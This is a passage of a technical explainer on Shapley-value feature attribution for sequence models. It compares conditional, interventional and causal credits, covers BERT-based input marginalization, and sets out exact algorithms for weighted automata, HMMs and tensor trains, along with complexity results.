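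Single symbols repeat across strings, but combinations soon become unique as they grow. If we store 1,000 DNA sequences in which the four letters are independent and equally common, keeping five letters leaves about one matching sequence on average, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Restoring more letters then changes little, and the credits move towards equality for reasons unrelated to the model. If the input is not in the data set, many coalitions have no match.

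### Why stay on the data?

Frye and colleagues point out that two models with the same output on every input that can occur get the same conditional credits. Their interventional credits can be very different. For example, with the two bits that are always equal, one model could return the first bit and another the second. For the input 11, the interventional credits are 1/2 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1/2 for the second. The conditional credits are 1/4 and 1/4 for each model.

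A company can use this to manipulate interventional credits. If the first bit records a person's sex and the second is a perfect stand-in for it, the company can replace the first model with the second, which keeps every decision the same but reduces the credit for sex to zero. With imperfect stand-ins, the company can retrain a model so that its outputs change mainly on combinations that rarely occur in real data.

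Frye and colleagues tried this with a neural network that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it further, penalizing any change in output when a person's recorded sex changes. The new network agreed with the old one on more than 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate, but the interventional credit for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional credits were similar for both networks.

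The second network does respond less to the recorded sex, so it would be too strong to call the zero false. The network presumably gets much of the same information from correlated features. The interventional credit correctly shows an auditor whether the network uses the recorded entry, but it is misleading as a test for indirect discrimination. The conditional credit would reveal that another feature may be standing in for sex, but it could also be positive for a harmless model that uses a correlated feature for good reason.

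In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features and a hidden bit that works much like the state in the two-state HMM. In 99% of the points, all features are noisy readings of this bit. In the outliers, which make up the other 1%, the first five features are readings of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, identified them perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest credits. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most noise. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

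The hybrids are a problem here because many are themselves outliers. But the test also depends on a particular idea of a correct answer. Half of the ordinary points have the opposite hidden bit, and compared with these, the outlier is unusual in its other fifteen features. An interventional average includes such comparisons. Conditioning mostly removes them once a few of the fifteen features are in place, because the replacements then follow the majority. Someone investigating an outlier probably wants them removed.

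Conditional credits also have a clear meaning for a model that predicts well. If the model outputs the true probability of a label given the whole input, v(S) is the true probability given only the kept part. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data in which ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional credits of a single model trained on all ten answers. Conditional credits can therefore show which inputs carry information about the label, which many scientific users care about more than how one particular model works.

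### Why intervene on the model's inputs?

Janzing and colleagues reply that an attribution should explain an algorithm, whose inputs can be changed independently even if the real features they represent cause each other. If we set the inputs in S and let the rest vary as usual, the expected output is exactly the interventional value.

Janzing and colleagues express this in the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a formal theory of causes. In this notation, do(X = x) means that we force X to take the value x, whereas ordinary conditioning means that we observe that value. We learn something about the first position of the HMM by observing a 1 in the second, but not by typing a 1 there. They therefore conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was itself the right method, and that attempts to improve it by conditioning made it worse.

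Their experiments add little to this argument. They tested linear models and defined the correct credit of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional values came closer to this than conditional ones on both simulated data and smartphone measurements. But for a linear model, credit defined this way is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiments show how far the two kinds of credit differ without showing which is better.

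The argument is strong for someone who wants to debug a model or predict what editing an input will do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behaves sensibly on the edited inputs. A language model's response to "The bank took interest pulse" is a fact about the algorithm, but it may not help explain the model's response to a normal sentence. *Rational Shapley Values* similarly recommends unconditioned replacements for studying the model. It recommends conditional ones for studying the system in which the model operates, where it would be unfair to penalise the model for impossible inputs such as teenage grandmothers.

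*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither form is right in general. An applicant who wants to know which changes would help to get a loan needs the interventional form, because it follows how the model uses each entry. In a study of gene expression in a type of blood cancer, the conditional form identified more of the genes that mattered. Researchers still disagree. Sarpong and Commey contrast Janzing and colleagues' recommendation with that of the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditioning in risk management because implausible inputs can give highly correlated features too much credit.

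### Splitting the credit or weighting by plausibility

If both answers are useful, one can report both. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each conditional credit into a direct part and a dependence part. When a symbol joins a coalition, they first insert it while the other replacements keep their previous distribution. The resulting change in the expected output is the direct part. They then update the distribution to account for the new symbol, and the further change is the dependence part.

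| Credits for 110, over 96 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 27 | 36 | −6 |
| Conditional | 31 | 40 | −14 |
| Direct part of the conditional credit | 25 | 34 | −6 |
| Dependence part of the conditional credit | 6 | 6 | −8 |

More than half of the 0's negative credit comes from what it suggests about the other symbols. The direct parts differ from the interventional credits because the replacements still depend on the symbols that arrived earlier. But a symbol that the model ignores has a direct part of zero, which is the property Sundararajan and Najmi want.

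Michiels and colleagues motivate the split with two examples of models that use only one of two correlated features. In the first, a court's model predicts reoffending from a convict's record and ignores race, and the explanation should show that race plays no direct role. In the second, a hospital's model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. They argue that obesity should get some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate. But this would work only if obesity raises the heart rate. If a third condition caused both, obesity could still get the same conditional credit.

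Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) find that conditional credits can also be manipulated, so they propose a different compromise in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. Dividing by the probability of the kept symbols can give rare inputs a large weight. If the kept symbols are an unusual combination, every string that matches them is rare, and their value depends entirely on how the model behaves on those strings.

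In their test, they altered a model of census incomes so that its dependence on sex was reversed for unlikely inputs, while more than 99% of its predictions on test data stayed the same. The baseline and interventional credits for sex became negative. Two estimates of the conditional credit fell by more than half. (For one of these, Yeh and colleagues altered the auxiliary network that estimates the conditional values. A company could do this only if it also controlled the audit.)

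Their own value function multiplies the model's output on the hybrid string by the probability p of that string:

v(S) = f(x_S; r_{N∖S}) · p(x_S; r_{N∖S})

Here r is a single reference. An implausible hybrid now has a value near zero whatever the model returns, and the credit for sex hardly changed in the test. However, the credits now reflect the probabilities of the strings as well as the model's outputs. One example is a model that returns 1 for every string, with the input 110, the reference 000 and the two-state HMM as p. The reference has probability 7/32 and the other three hybrids have 3/32 each, so both 1s get a credit of −1/16. Since the model treats all strings alike, these credits reflect only that 110 is less probable than 000. For long strings, probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, so these differences could easily dominate the credits.

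The amount of computation required is another reason to look for alternatives. Frye and colleagues estimate conditional values either with a generator that fills in the missing features or with a surrogate, a network trained to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. The surrogate was more accurate than the generator and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. On the drug survey, its mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0436, whereas replacements that ignored the kept answers had an error of 0.0634. Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate with a perfect fit to its training data reproduces the averages over exact matches, and so also tends to equalise credits. Frye and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the surrogate's settings on data not used in training.

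### Using a known order of causes

Conditioning makes no distinction between causes and effects. Snow is evidence of winter and winter is a cause of snow, and a conditional Shapley value uses both connections in the same way. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead let the replacements respond only to the effects of the kept features:

v(S) = E [ f(z) | do(z_S = x_S) ]

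Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to the inputs of a program, which don't affect each other. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real features. In one of their examples, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. The interventional credit of the season is zero, so two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, have identical explanations, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and may be cool for autumn. The causal credit of the season includes its effect through the temperature. If the season depended on the temperature instead, its causal credit would be zero.

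The same distinction applies to strings. Suppose a model returns the second symbol, the input is 11, and the two-state HMM describes how strings arise. The HMM's hidden state causes both symbols, so forcing the first to be 1 has no effect on the second. But a Markov chain in which the first symbol influences the second can give each of the four strings the same probability as the HMM does.

| Shapley value | Position 1 | Position 2 |
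|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| Causal, with a hidden common cause | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, if symbol 1 influences symbol 2 | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| Asymmetric conditional, symbol 1 first | 1/8 | 3/8 |

An analyst needs to know how these strings arise to determine which causal row applies, because no amount of data on the strings alone is enough.

The last row follows *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which gives up symmetry so that some orders of arrival can count more than others. If we count only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects, the first symbol gets the full 1/8 by which it raises the expected output, instead of half. This suits explanations that trace an outcome back to its earliest cause. Heskes and colleagues object that the credits can change even when the assumed cause has no effect. If a model returns 1 when two independent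 random bits differ, each bit gets 1/4 for an output of 1. Declaring the first bit a cause of the second changes the credits to 0 and 1/2, although the bits are still independent.

Among sequences, event logs seem best suited to these methods, because an earlier event can cause a later one but not the reverse. Word order is a poor substitute for causal order, since writers often choose the beginning of a sentence with its end in mind. Analysts don't need to know every causal link, because the software package *shapr* (2025) accepts a partial causal order of groups of features, along with whether the features in each group share a hidden cause.

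*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) makes causal values easier to use when a full causal diagram is available. It proves that if the data and the diagram determine the effect of forcing each variable on its own, they also determine the effects of all combinations. An analyst with 20 variables can therefore check 20 effects instead of about a million. The paper's exact algorithm saves time when some variables block others. If a variable affects the outcome only through a second one, forcing the first makes no difference once the second is forced. The algorithm saves no time in this way on a model that reads every position of a string directly, because no symbol can block another and all 2ⁿ coalitions remain distinct.

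Causal knowledge also matters when scientists use conditional credits to learn about the world. *cc-Shapley* shows that conditioning can create misleading associations even with only two features. Suppose a disease and an unrelated medicine both raise a blood marker. Among people with the same high marker, those who take the medicine are less likely to be ill. A good model will use this association, so the medicine can get negative credit, as if it protected against the disease. The paper proposes replacing some of the conditioning with interventions based on a causal diagram.

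### Replacing words with a language model's guesses

For text, a masked language model such as BERT can suggest replacements that fit the remaining words. An early method of this kind was input marginalization, which Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied to classifiers of film reviews and of pairs of sentences. It handles one token at a time:

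1. Mask the token and let BERT assign a probability to every token that could fill the gap.
2. Insert each candidate with a probability above 0.00001 and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.

In the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. When BERT chooses the replacement based on the rest of the sentence, it usually puts the comma back. It gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, although that word would lower the probability of a positive review to 0.457. The comma therefore gets almost no credit.

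This procedure considers only coalitions with a single token missing, so it does not compute a Shapley value. It has the same weakness as every other method that removes one symbol at a time. For the input 110 and the two-state HMM, using plain outputs instead of log-odds gives credits of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1, although the output exceeds the average by only 19/32.

To evaluate the method, Kim and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the tokens in 700 film reviews, starting with those that had the most credit, and tracked the classifier's probability for its original answer. They then measured the area under the curve of this probability against the share of tokens replaced, which is smaller if the probability falls quickly. The area was 0.4972 when the credits came from input marginalization, 0.5170 when they came from replacing each token with an unknown-word token, and 0.5284 when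 they came from replacing each token with a padding token.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, also found that input marginalization beat both placeholder tokens on this test, but they argue that the test favoured it because both the method and the test used BERT to replace tokens. When the test deleted tokens instead, input marginalization came last of four methods, with an area of 0.4732, and computing each token's credit by deleting it came first, with 0.4241. That test favours deletion, so they tried others. In one, they removed the words with the most credit from all training and test reviews and retrained the classifier. When they removed 10% of the words, accuracy fell slightly further with the words chosen by deletion, but the other five comparisons showed no significant difference. On a task with long passages, credits from deletion recovered 29% of the words that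 people had marked as important, compared with 6% for input marginalization.

Pham and colleagues also found that a word gets almost no credit if the language model can easily predict it from the rest of the sentence. A better language model would make this flaw worse. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when only that word is missing. The average output over replacements is therefore almost the same as the original output, and "hot" gets almost no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. The credits of such words stayed near zero even after the researchers randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer.

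This affects conditional Shapley values less because they also include coalitions in which the neighbouring words are missing. With the two bits that are always equal, removing either one alone changes nothing, since the other reveals it. Input marginalization therefore gives both bits zero, but their conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" could likewise share credit, although the shares would not show which of the three words the classifier relies on.

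Pham and colleagues' results are also less discouraging for coalitions with many missing words. Deleting one word lowered their classifiers' accuracy by only one to five points, which leaves little for realistic replacements to improve. Deleting about half of the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Many of the coalitions in a Shapley value are missing about that many words, as are many of the texts used by LIME, a method that fits a linear model to outputs on inputs with random words removed. When BERT filled the gaps, LIME's explanations did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though they agreed no better with the words that people had marked. These replacements were BERT's single best guesses, whereas a conditional Shapley value averages over all plausible replacements.

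Realistic replacements have not become standard for Shapley values of text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) still replaces the removed tokens with padding tokens and describes this as common practice.

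## Computing exact values for weighted automata

An analyst has to estimate Shapley values for a large neural network from a sample of coalitions, but can compute them exactly for a weighted automaton, even the interventional ones. For a DNA string of length 100, the exact calculation doesn't list all 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions and 4¹⁰⁰ possible references. It moves through the string from left to right and, after each position, adds together all the cases that the remaining symbols will affect in the same way.

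### An automaton that finds 11

A weighted automaton with m states consists of a row vector α of m start weights, an m × m matrix A_σ for each symbol σ, and a column vector β of m end weights. Its output on the string w₁w₂…wₙ is

f(w) = α A_{w₁} A_{w₂} ⋯ A_{wₙ} β

The model that looks for 11 needs three states.

| State | Meaning | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no 11 so far, and the last symbol is not a 1 | none | one |
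| one | no 11 so far, and the last symbol is a 1 | none | found |
| found | the string already contains 11 | found | found |

The matrix A_σ has a 1 in row j and column k if the symbol σ leads from state j to state k, and a 0 elsewhere. Only "none" has a start weight of 1, and only "found" has an end weight of 1. On the input 110, the row vector changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1), and stays there, so the output is 1.

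The weights can be any real numbers, so an automaton can also return counts, probabilities or scores. Changing two rows makes this automaton count how often 11 occurs. After a 1, "none" passes a weight of 1 to both "one" and itself, and after a 0, "one" passes on nothing. The output on 111 is then 2.

### Which models have this form

Linear recurrent networks, like HMMs, can be written as weighted automata. At each symbol σ, such a network updates a vector h to B_σh + c_σ, without the nonlinear function that ordinary recurrent networks apply. If we append a constant 1 to h, the update becomes multiplication by a single matrix for each symbol, so a network whose h has d entries is a weighted automaton with d + 1 states.

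Researchers also extract weighted automata from ordinary recurrent networks and use them as stand-ins, assuming that automata are more transparent. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the literature had no formal argument for this assumption, and they studied how hard exact Shapley values are to compute partly to provide one. A stand-in's credits explain its own output, but if that output differs from the network's by at most ε on every hybrid string, its credits differ from the network's by at most 2ε. However, people usually check a stand-in on ordinary strings, and it may be much less accurate on hybrids.

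The other limit is the size of the automaton. An automaton that checks whether a string contains all of ten given symbols needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each subset of the symbols that may have occurred so far. With twenty symbols, it needs about a million. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton is therefore useful only if the automaton is small.

### One pass over all coalitions and references

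To compute the interventional credit of position i, we need the total value of all coalitions of each size, once with position i kept and once with it replaced. Let aₖ be the sum of v(S ∪ {i}) over all coalitions S that have k positions and lack i, and let bₖ be the sum of v(S) over the same coalitions. The Shapley formula then becomes

φᵢ = Σₖ [ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! ] × (aₖ − bₖ)

with k running from 0 to n − 1.

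We can process the rest of the string knowing only the current state of the automaton, the current state of the HMM that generates the references, and the number of positions kept so far. For each number k of kept positions, we store a table V with one row per automaton state and one column per HMM state. As before, π is the HMM's start vector, T is its transition matrix, and M_σ = diag(O_σ) T.

1. Begin with the single table V = αᵀπ, for k = 0.
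2. At each position t other than i, derive two new tables from every table V. To keep the symbol, let the automaton read xₜ and let the HMM move on, which gives A_{xₜ}ᵀ V T, and raise k by 1. To replace it, let the HMM emit each possible symbol and let the automaton read that symbol, which gives Σ_σ A_σᵀ V M_σ, and leave k alone. Add up the tables that now have the same k.
3. At position i, only keep the symbol in one run and only replace it in another. Do not change k in either run.
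4. After the last position, compute βᵀV1 for every k, where 1 is a column of ones. The run that keeps position i yields the aₖ and the other run yields the bₖ.

The HMM advances at every position, even where we keep the input's symbol, because interventional sampling draws the whole reference string first and then overwrites part of it. If the HMM paused at kept positions, later replacements would have the wrong distribution.

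In the running example, each table entry is a sum of probabilities over coalitions. With negative weights, the entries no longer have this meaning, but the computation is the same because it uses only addition and multiplication.

### Position 1 of 110

Take the same two-state HMM as before. In the run that replaces position 1, the tables after two positions are as follows.

| Kept so far | Automaton state | HMM in A | HMM in B |
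|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4/32 | 12/32 |
| 0 | one | 3/32 | 3/32 |
| 0 | found | 9/32 | 1/32 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | one | 4/32 | 12/32 |
| 1 | found | 12/32 | 4/32 |

The last symbol of the input is a 0. If we keep it, no new 11 can arise, so the weight on "found" stays the same and moves up by one in k. This contributes 10/32 to b₁ from k = 0 and gives b₂ = 16/32 from k = 1. If we replace it, the weight on "one" can also reach "found", with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. This adds 3/32 to the existing 10/32 for k = 0, so b₀ = 13/32, and 6/32 to the existing 16/32 for k = 1, which makes 22/32. Adding the 10/32 from keeping the symbol gives b₁ = 32/32.

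The run that keeps position 1 gives a₀ = 16/32, a₁ = 48/32 and a₂ = 32/32. (The value 48/32 exceeds 1 because it is the sum of the values of two coalitions.) The differences are 3/32, 16/32 and 16/32, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The credit is therefore

3/96 + 8/96 + 16/96 = 27/96

which agrees with the result from listing all eight coalitions. Here the tables save nothing, because three positions have so few coalitions. The saving comes from adding up the tables with the same k. The number of coalitions doubles with every further position, while the number of tables grows by one.

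### How long it takes

Let K be the number of HMM states and |Σ| the number of symbols in the alphabet. Replacing a symbol applies |Σ| matrices of size m × m to a table with K columns, which takes |Σ|m²K multiplications, and moving the HMM on takes another mK². With up to n tables at each of n positions, one credit takes on the order of

n² (|Σ| m² K + m K²)

multiplications. For a DNA string of length 100, an automaton with 20 states and an HMM with 10, this comes to roughly 200 million, or about a second on a laptop. If each symbol leads from each state to only one other, as in the automaton for 11, m² falls to m.

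Repeating this for all n positions would take n times as long, but there is a way to avoid both the repetition and the counting. The Shapley weights are integrals:

k! (n − k − 1)! / n! = ∫₀¹ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dp

Suppose we keep each position other than i with probability p, independently of the others. Let Dᵢ(p) be the expected value with i kept minus the expected value with i replaced. The credit of i is the integral of Dᵢ(p) from 0 to 1. For position 1 of the running example, D₁(p) = (3 + 10p + 3p²)/32, and its integral is (3 + 5 + 1)/32 = 9/32 = 27/96.

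For a fixed p, there is no need to keep track of coalition sizes, so one table per position is enough. A forward pass and a matching backward pass, as in the Baum–Welch algorithm, give Dᵢ(p) for every position at once. Since Dᵢ is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical integration method, computes the integral exactly, apart from rounding error, from ⌈n/2⌉ values of p. Computing all 100 credits for the DNA string then takes about as long as computing one did before. The method also avoids very large factorials.

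### Swap, do and projection

Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional values take only polynomial time for every weighted automaton and every HMM. Their proof states the calculation in terms of patterns. With w as the input, the credit of position i is

φᵢ = E_p E_z [ f(do(swap(p, wᵢ, i), z, w)) − f(do(p, z, w)) ]

z is a reference string drawn from the HMM, and p is a random pattern of the input with # at position i, drawn with probability equal to its Shapley weight. As before, `swap` restores the input's symbol at position i, and `do` replaces each # with the symbol at the same position in z.

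The proof turns each part of this formula into an automaton. Some of these automata read several strings in parallel, one symbol from each at a time:

- One automaton reads a pattern and returns its Shapley weight.
- Another reads a pattern, a reference and a third string. It returns 1 if the third string is the hybrid of the pattern and the reference, and 0 otherwise.
- A variant of this automaton does the same after restoring the symbol at position i.

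The key operation is projection, which multiplies the outputs of two automata and sums over every string that one of them can read. Three projections give the credit. The first sums over hybrid strings weighted by the model's output, the second over references weighted by their probabilities, and the third over patterns weighted by their Shapley weights.

We can sum an automaton's outputs over all strings of length n without evaluating each string, because the sum of all products of n matrices, with one matrix chosen for each position, is the product of n sums. For the automaton that finds 11, multiplying the start vector by A₀ + A₁ three times gives (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 3). The last entry of the final vector is the number of strings of length 3 that contain 11. For length 100, the same method takes 100 multiplications instead of 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations. To multiply the outputs of two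 automata, we build a combined automaton with one state for each pair of states. Its matrices are Kronecker products, which contain every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. The rows and columns of the table V list these pairs for the model and the HMM.

The construction is very inefficient as an algorithm. For a string of length n, the automaton for the Shapley weights has on the order of n³ states, and the running times in the paper grow as n⁹ if every matrix is stored in full. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to optimise it. Almost all entries of these matrices are zero, because several automata track the same position separately. The tables above avoid most of this waste and reduce the growth to n². But the general construction is modular, so replacing one automaton in the formula changes the kind of attribution and the proof still holds.

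### Single references, trees and linear models

Baseline values need only one such replacement, an HMM that always generates the reference string r. The tables then have no columns for the HMM, and the automaton reads rₜ in the replace step. Computing one credit takes about n²m² multiplications. For a dataset of references, the simplest method is to repeat this for each stored string and average the credits.

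The theorem also covers decision trees, because one can write the features of a table row as a string, one symbol per feature. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is then a pattern. If a path asks whether the second feature is 1 and the fourth is 0, its pattern is #1#0. A small automaton can check whether a string matches a pattern and return the value at the leaf. Since every input follows exactly one path, the tree's output is the sum of these automata's outputs. Placing automata side by side adds their outputs, and their numbers of states add up too instead of multiplying. A regression ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees with fixed weights, is therefore also a weighted automaton of manageable size. (This doesn't work for ensembles whose trees vote on a class, because a threshold is not a sum.)

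TreeSHAP, the most popular exact algorithm for trees, averages over a stored dataset. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, later research showed that it computes interventional values, although its designers had presented it as a method for conditional ones. The automaton method allows any HMM in place of the dataset, which is useful when the dataset is small and the features have a natural order, as monthly measurements do.

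For linear models the extension adds little. If the model adds up a weight c(t, σ) for the symbol σ at each position t, the interventional credit of position i is c(i, xᵢ) minus the average of c(i, zᵢ) over the references. Dependence between the positions makes no difference, so nobody needs an automaton to compute it. (The automaton that the paper's appendix prints for linear models would also give wrong results, because it multiplies the weights along a chain instead of adding them. Two states per position solve this, one for paths that have already picked up a weight and one for paths that have not.)

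### Averaging the credits over inputs

A credit explains one output. To find out which positions matter to a model in general, Marzouk and colleagues also consider global Shapley values, which average a position's credit over inputs from the distribution D:

Φᵢ = E_{x∼D} [ φᵢ(x) ]

They show that global interventional values can also be computed in polynomial time, using an automaton that reads the input as one more string, but these values are always zero. The input x and the reference z both come from D, so swapping them changes no average. A coalition S therefore has the same average value as its complement, which keeps exactly the positions that S replaces. It follows that adding position i to a coalition S without i, and adding it to the coalition of all positions outside S ∪ {i}, change the average value by opposite amounts. These two coalitions have equal Shapley weights, so their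 contributions cancel for any model and distribution. Global conditional values are also zero, because the average of v(S) over inputs from D equals the model's average output for every S.

Global baseline values add up to the average output minus the output on the reference, so in general they do not vanish. By the same exchange, they equal the interventional credits of the reference string with the signs reversed. For the two-state HMM and the reference 110, they are −27/96, −36/96 and 6/96.

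A better way to summarise interventional credits is to draw the inputs from one HMM and the references from another, for instance to compare accepted applications with rejected ones. The automaton method handles this unchanged. Another is to explain an output that depends on the case, such as the probability of the correct label.

We can also average the squares of the credits exactly. Summing over patterns and references but not over inputs gives an automaton that reads an input and returns the credit of position i. The product of this automaton with itself returns the square, and one more projection averages it over D. For the model that looks for 11 and uniform bits, the square roots of these averages are about 0.16, 0.39 and 0.16, so the middle position matters more than twice as much as either end. Absolute values are more common than squares, but products and sums can't produce them,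 so they usually require sampling.

### Conditional values for Markov chains

Conditioning adds a division. If P(p) is the probability that a random string matches the pattern p, the conditional value of p is

v(p) = [ Σ_{z matches p} P(z) f(z) ] / P(p)

The sum in the numerator is no harder to compute than before. But P(p) differs between patterns, so we must divide by it before adding up the coalitions, and weighted automata cannot, in general, divide their outputs, although they can multiply them.

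Marzouk and de la Higuera found a way around this for Markov chains. In a Markov chain, a kept symbol makes everything before it irrelevant to everything after it. The probability of a pattern therefore splits into one factor for the first kept symbol and one for each pair of neighbouring kept symbols. In their example, the pattern a#a#b has the probability

P(z₁ = a) × P(z₃ = a | z₁ = a) × P(z₅ = b | z₃ = a)

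P(p) is a product of the probabilities of each kept symbol given the previous one, so an automaton can compute 1/P(p) by multiplying by one reciprocal at each kept symbol. Multiplying the chain's transition matrices across the gap between two kept symbols gives the probability for that step. The automaton's state must therefore record the current position, the last kept position and the symbol there.

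The method of tables therefore still works, with two changes. The keep step now requires the chain itself to produce xₜ, and it divides by the probability of xₜ given the previous kept symbol. The tables also need an extra index for the last kept position, which makes the calculation about n times as long. Marzouk and de la Higuera assume that all start and transition probabilities are positive, so no pattern has probability zero.

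As an example, let a chain of bits start with 0 or 1 with equal probability and repeat the previous bit with probability 5/8. It then gives neighbouring pairs the same probabilities as the two-state HMM. The pattern 1#0 has probability 1/2 × 15/32 = 15/64. Of the two strings that match it, only 110 contains 11, and its probability is 1/2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/128. The value of the pattern is 15/128 × 64/15 = 1/2. Doing this for all eight patterns gives these credits:

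| Conditional credits for 110, over 96 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 24.75 | 42 | −12 |
| Two-state HMM | 31 | 40 | −14 |

The first and last bits depend on each other less in the chain than in the HMM, which lowers the first credit by a fifth.

The HMM's probabilities don't split in this way. After a 1 at position 2, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 5/8. If position 1 also holds a 1, the probability rises to 7/10, because state A is then more likely. So each factor depends on all the earlier kept symbols, and a small automaton can't track every combination of them.

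Marzouk and de la Higuera write that their method extends easily to chains in which each symbol depends on the previous few. There is a problem with this when each symbol depends on the previous two.

Suppose we keep every second symbol. The symbols in between still influence each other, since each is two places from the next, and they act like the hidden states of an HMM. The probability of a kept symbol can then depend on all the kept symbols before it, so the factors no longer involve only neighbours. Interventional values avoid this problem because such chains are HMMs and computing the values requires no division.

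Implementations should use the standard Shapley weights instead of the ones in the 2024 paper. The paper's formula compares each coalition S with S without i, but weights the difference as if S were the smaller of the two. In the version for patterns, the factor should be 1 divided by the number of kept symbols, and the sum should include the full input. The paper divides by the number of # symbols instead and leaves out the full input. For 110 with the reference 000, the printed formula gives 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 2/3 instead of 1. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, since the correct weights are just as easy to compute.

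### Tensor trains and parallel processors

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the interventional result to tensor trains. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A model that reads strings of length n is a tensor with n indices, one per position, but storing an output for every string is impossible unless n is small. A tensor train instead stores one matrix per symbol at each position and multiplies the matrices that the string selects. It is therefore a weighted automaton for strings of one fixed length, whose matrices and number of states can change from position to position.

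Both the model and the distribution can be tensor trains. This allows distributions beyond HMMs, such as Born machines, which come from quantum physics. A Born machine computes a number, possibly negative, for each string, and the string's probability is proportional to the square of that number. A tensor train can also compute the square, using one state for each pair of states of the original. In the method of tables, the matrices of such a distribution replace the HMM's matrices.

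The paper also shows that the computation can be sped up by running it in parallel. The method of tables has to finish one position before it starts the next, but matrix products can be grouped in any way. With enough processors, one can multiply the matrices of positions 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and so on at the same time, then keep multiplying the results in pairs until one matrix remains. A string of 1,024 positions takes ten such rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that the total time grows only with the square of a logarithm if the number of processors can grow polynomially. The same holds for decision trees, regression ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, since all of these are tensor trains.

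The parallel method needs a very large number of processors because the matrices in the proof track both the position to explain and the size of the coalition. They therefore have n² rows for each pair of a model state and a distribution state. In the DNA example that is two million rows, although most entries are zero. On real hardware, the integral over p looks more practical. At a fixed p the matrices have only 200 rows, and the computations for the 50 values of p can run at the same time on separate processors. The appendix also repeats the mistake in the Shapley weights.

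## Where exact computation is provably hard

The exact methods for weighted automata work because a few matrix products can add up the outputs of exponentially many strings. Most neural networks have no such shortcut. For several kinds of model, there are proofs that every exact method must be slow in some cases if P differs from NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Almost all computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

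- A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, such as deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.
- A problem is coNP-hard if the same holds for every problem whose "no" answers have evidence that is easy to check, such as deciding whether all choices of values satisfy a formula.
- A problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P") if a fast algorithm for it would also count solutions, for instance how many choices of values satisfy a formula.

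The first two labels have the same practical implication, because an algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question also answers its opposite. Counting is at least as hard as either kind of problem, and probably much harder.

Marzouk and colleagues worked out for which combinations of model and Shapley value exact computation is hard. The table gives the results for references drawn from an HMM, except for baseline values, which use a single reference string.

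| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Sigmoid network | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees that vote on a class | NP-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

In the last three rows, the interventional and conditional values are hard to compute even when the symbols at different positions are independent. For weighted automata, conditional values can be computed in polynomial time for independent symbols and for Markov chains, but computing them is at least NP-hard for a stored dataset.

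### Credits that count accepted strings

Suppose a model returns only 0 or 1, and the references are uniformly random. By efficiency,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − (share of strings of length n that score 1)

Anyone who has the exact credits can therefore calculate how many strings the model accepts. For the input 110 and uniform bits, for example, the credits sum to 5/8, which is 1 − 3/8, so three of the eight strings contain 11. Computing the credits is thus at least as hard as deciding whether the model accepts any string.

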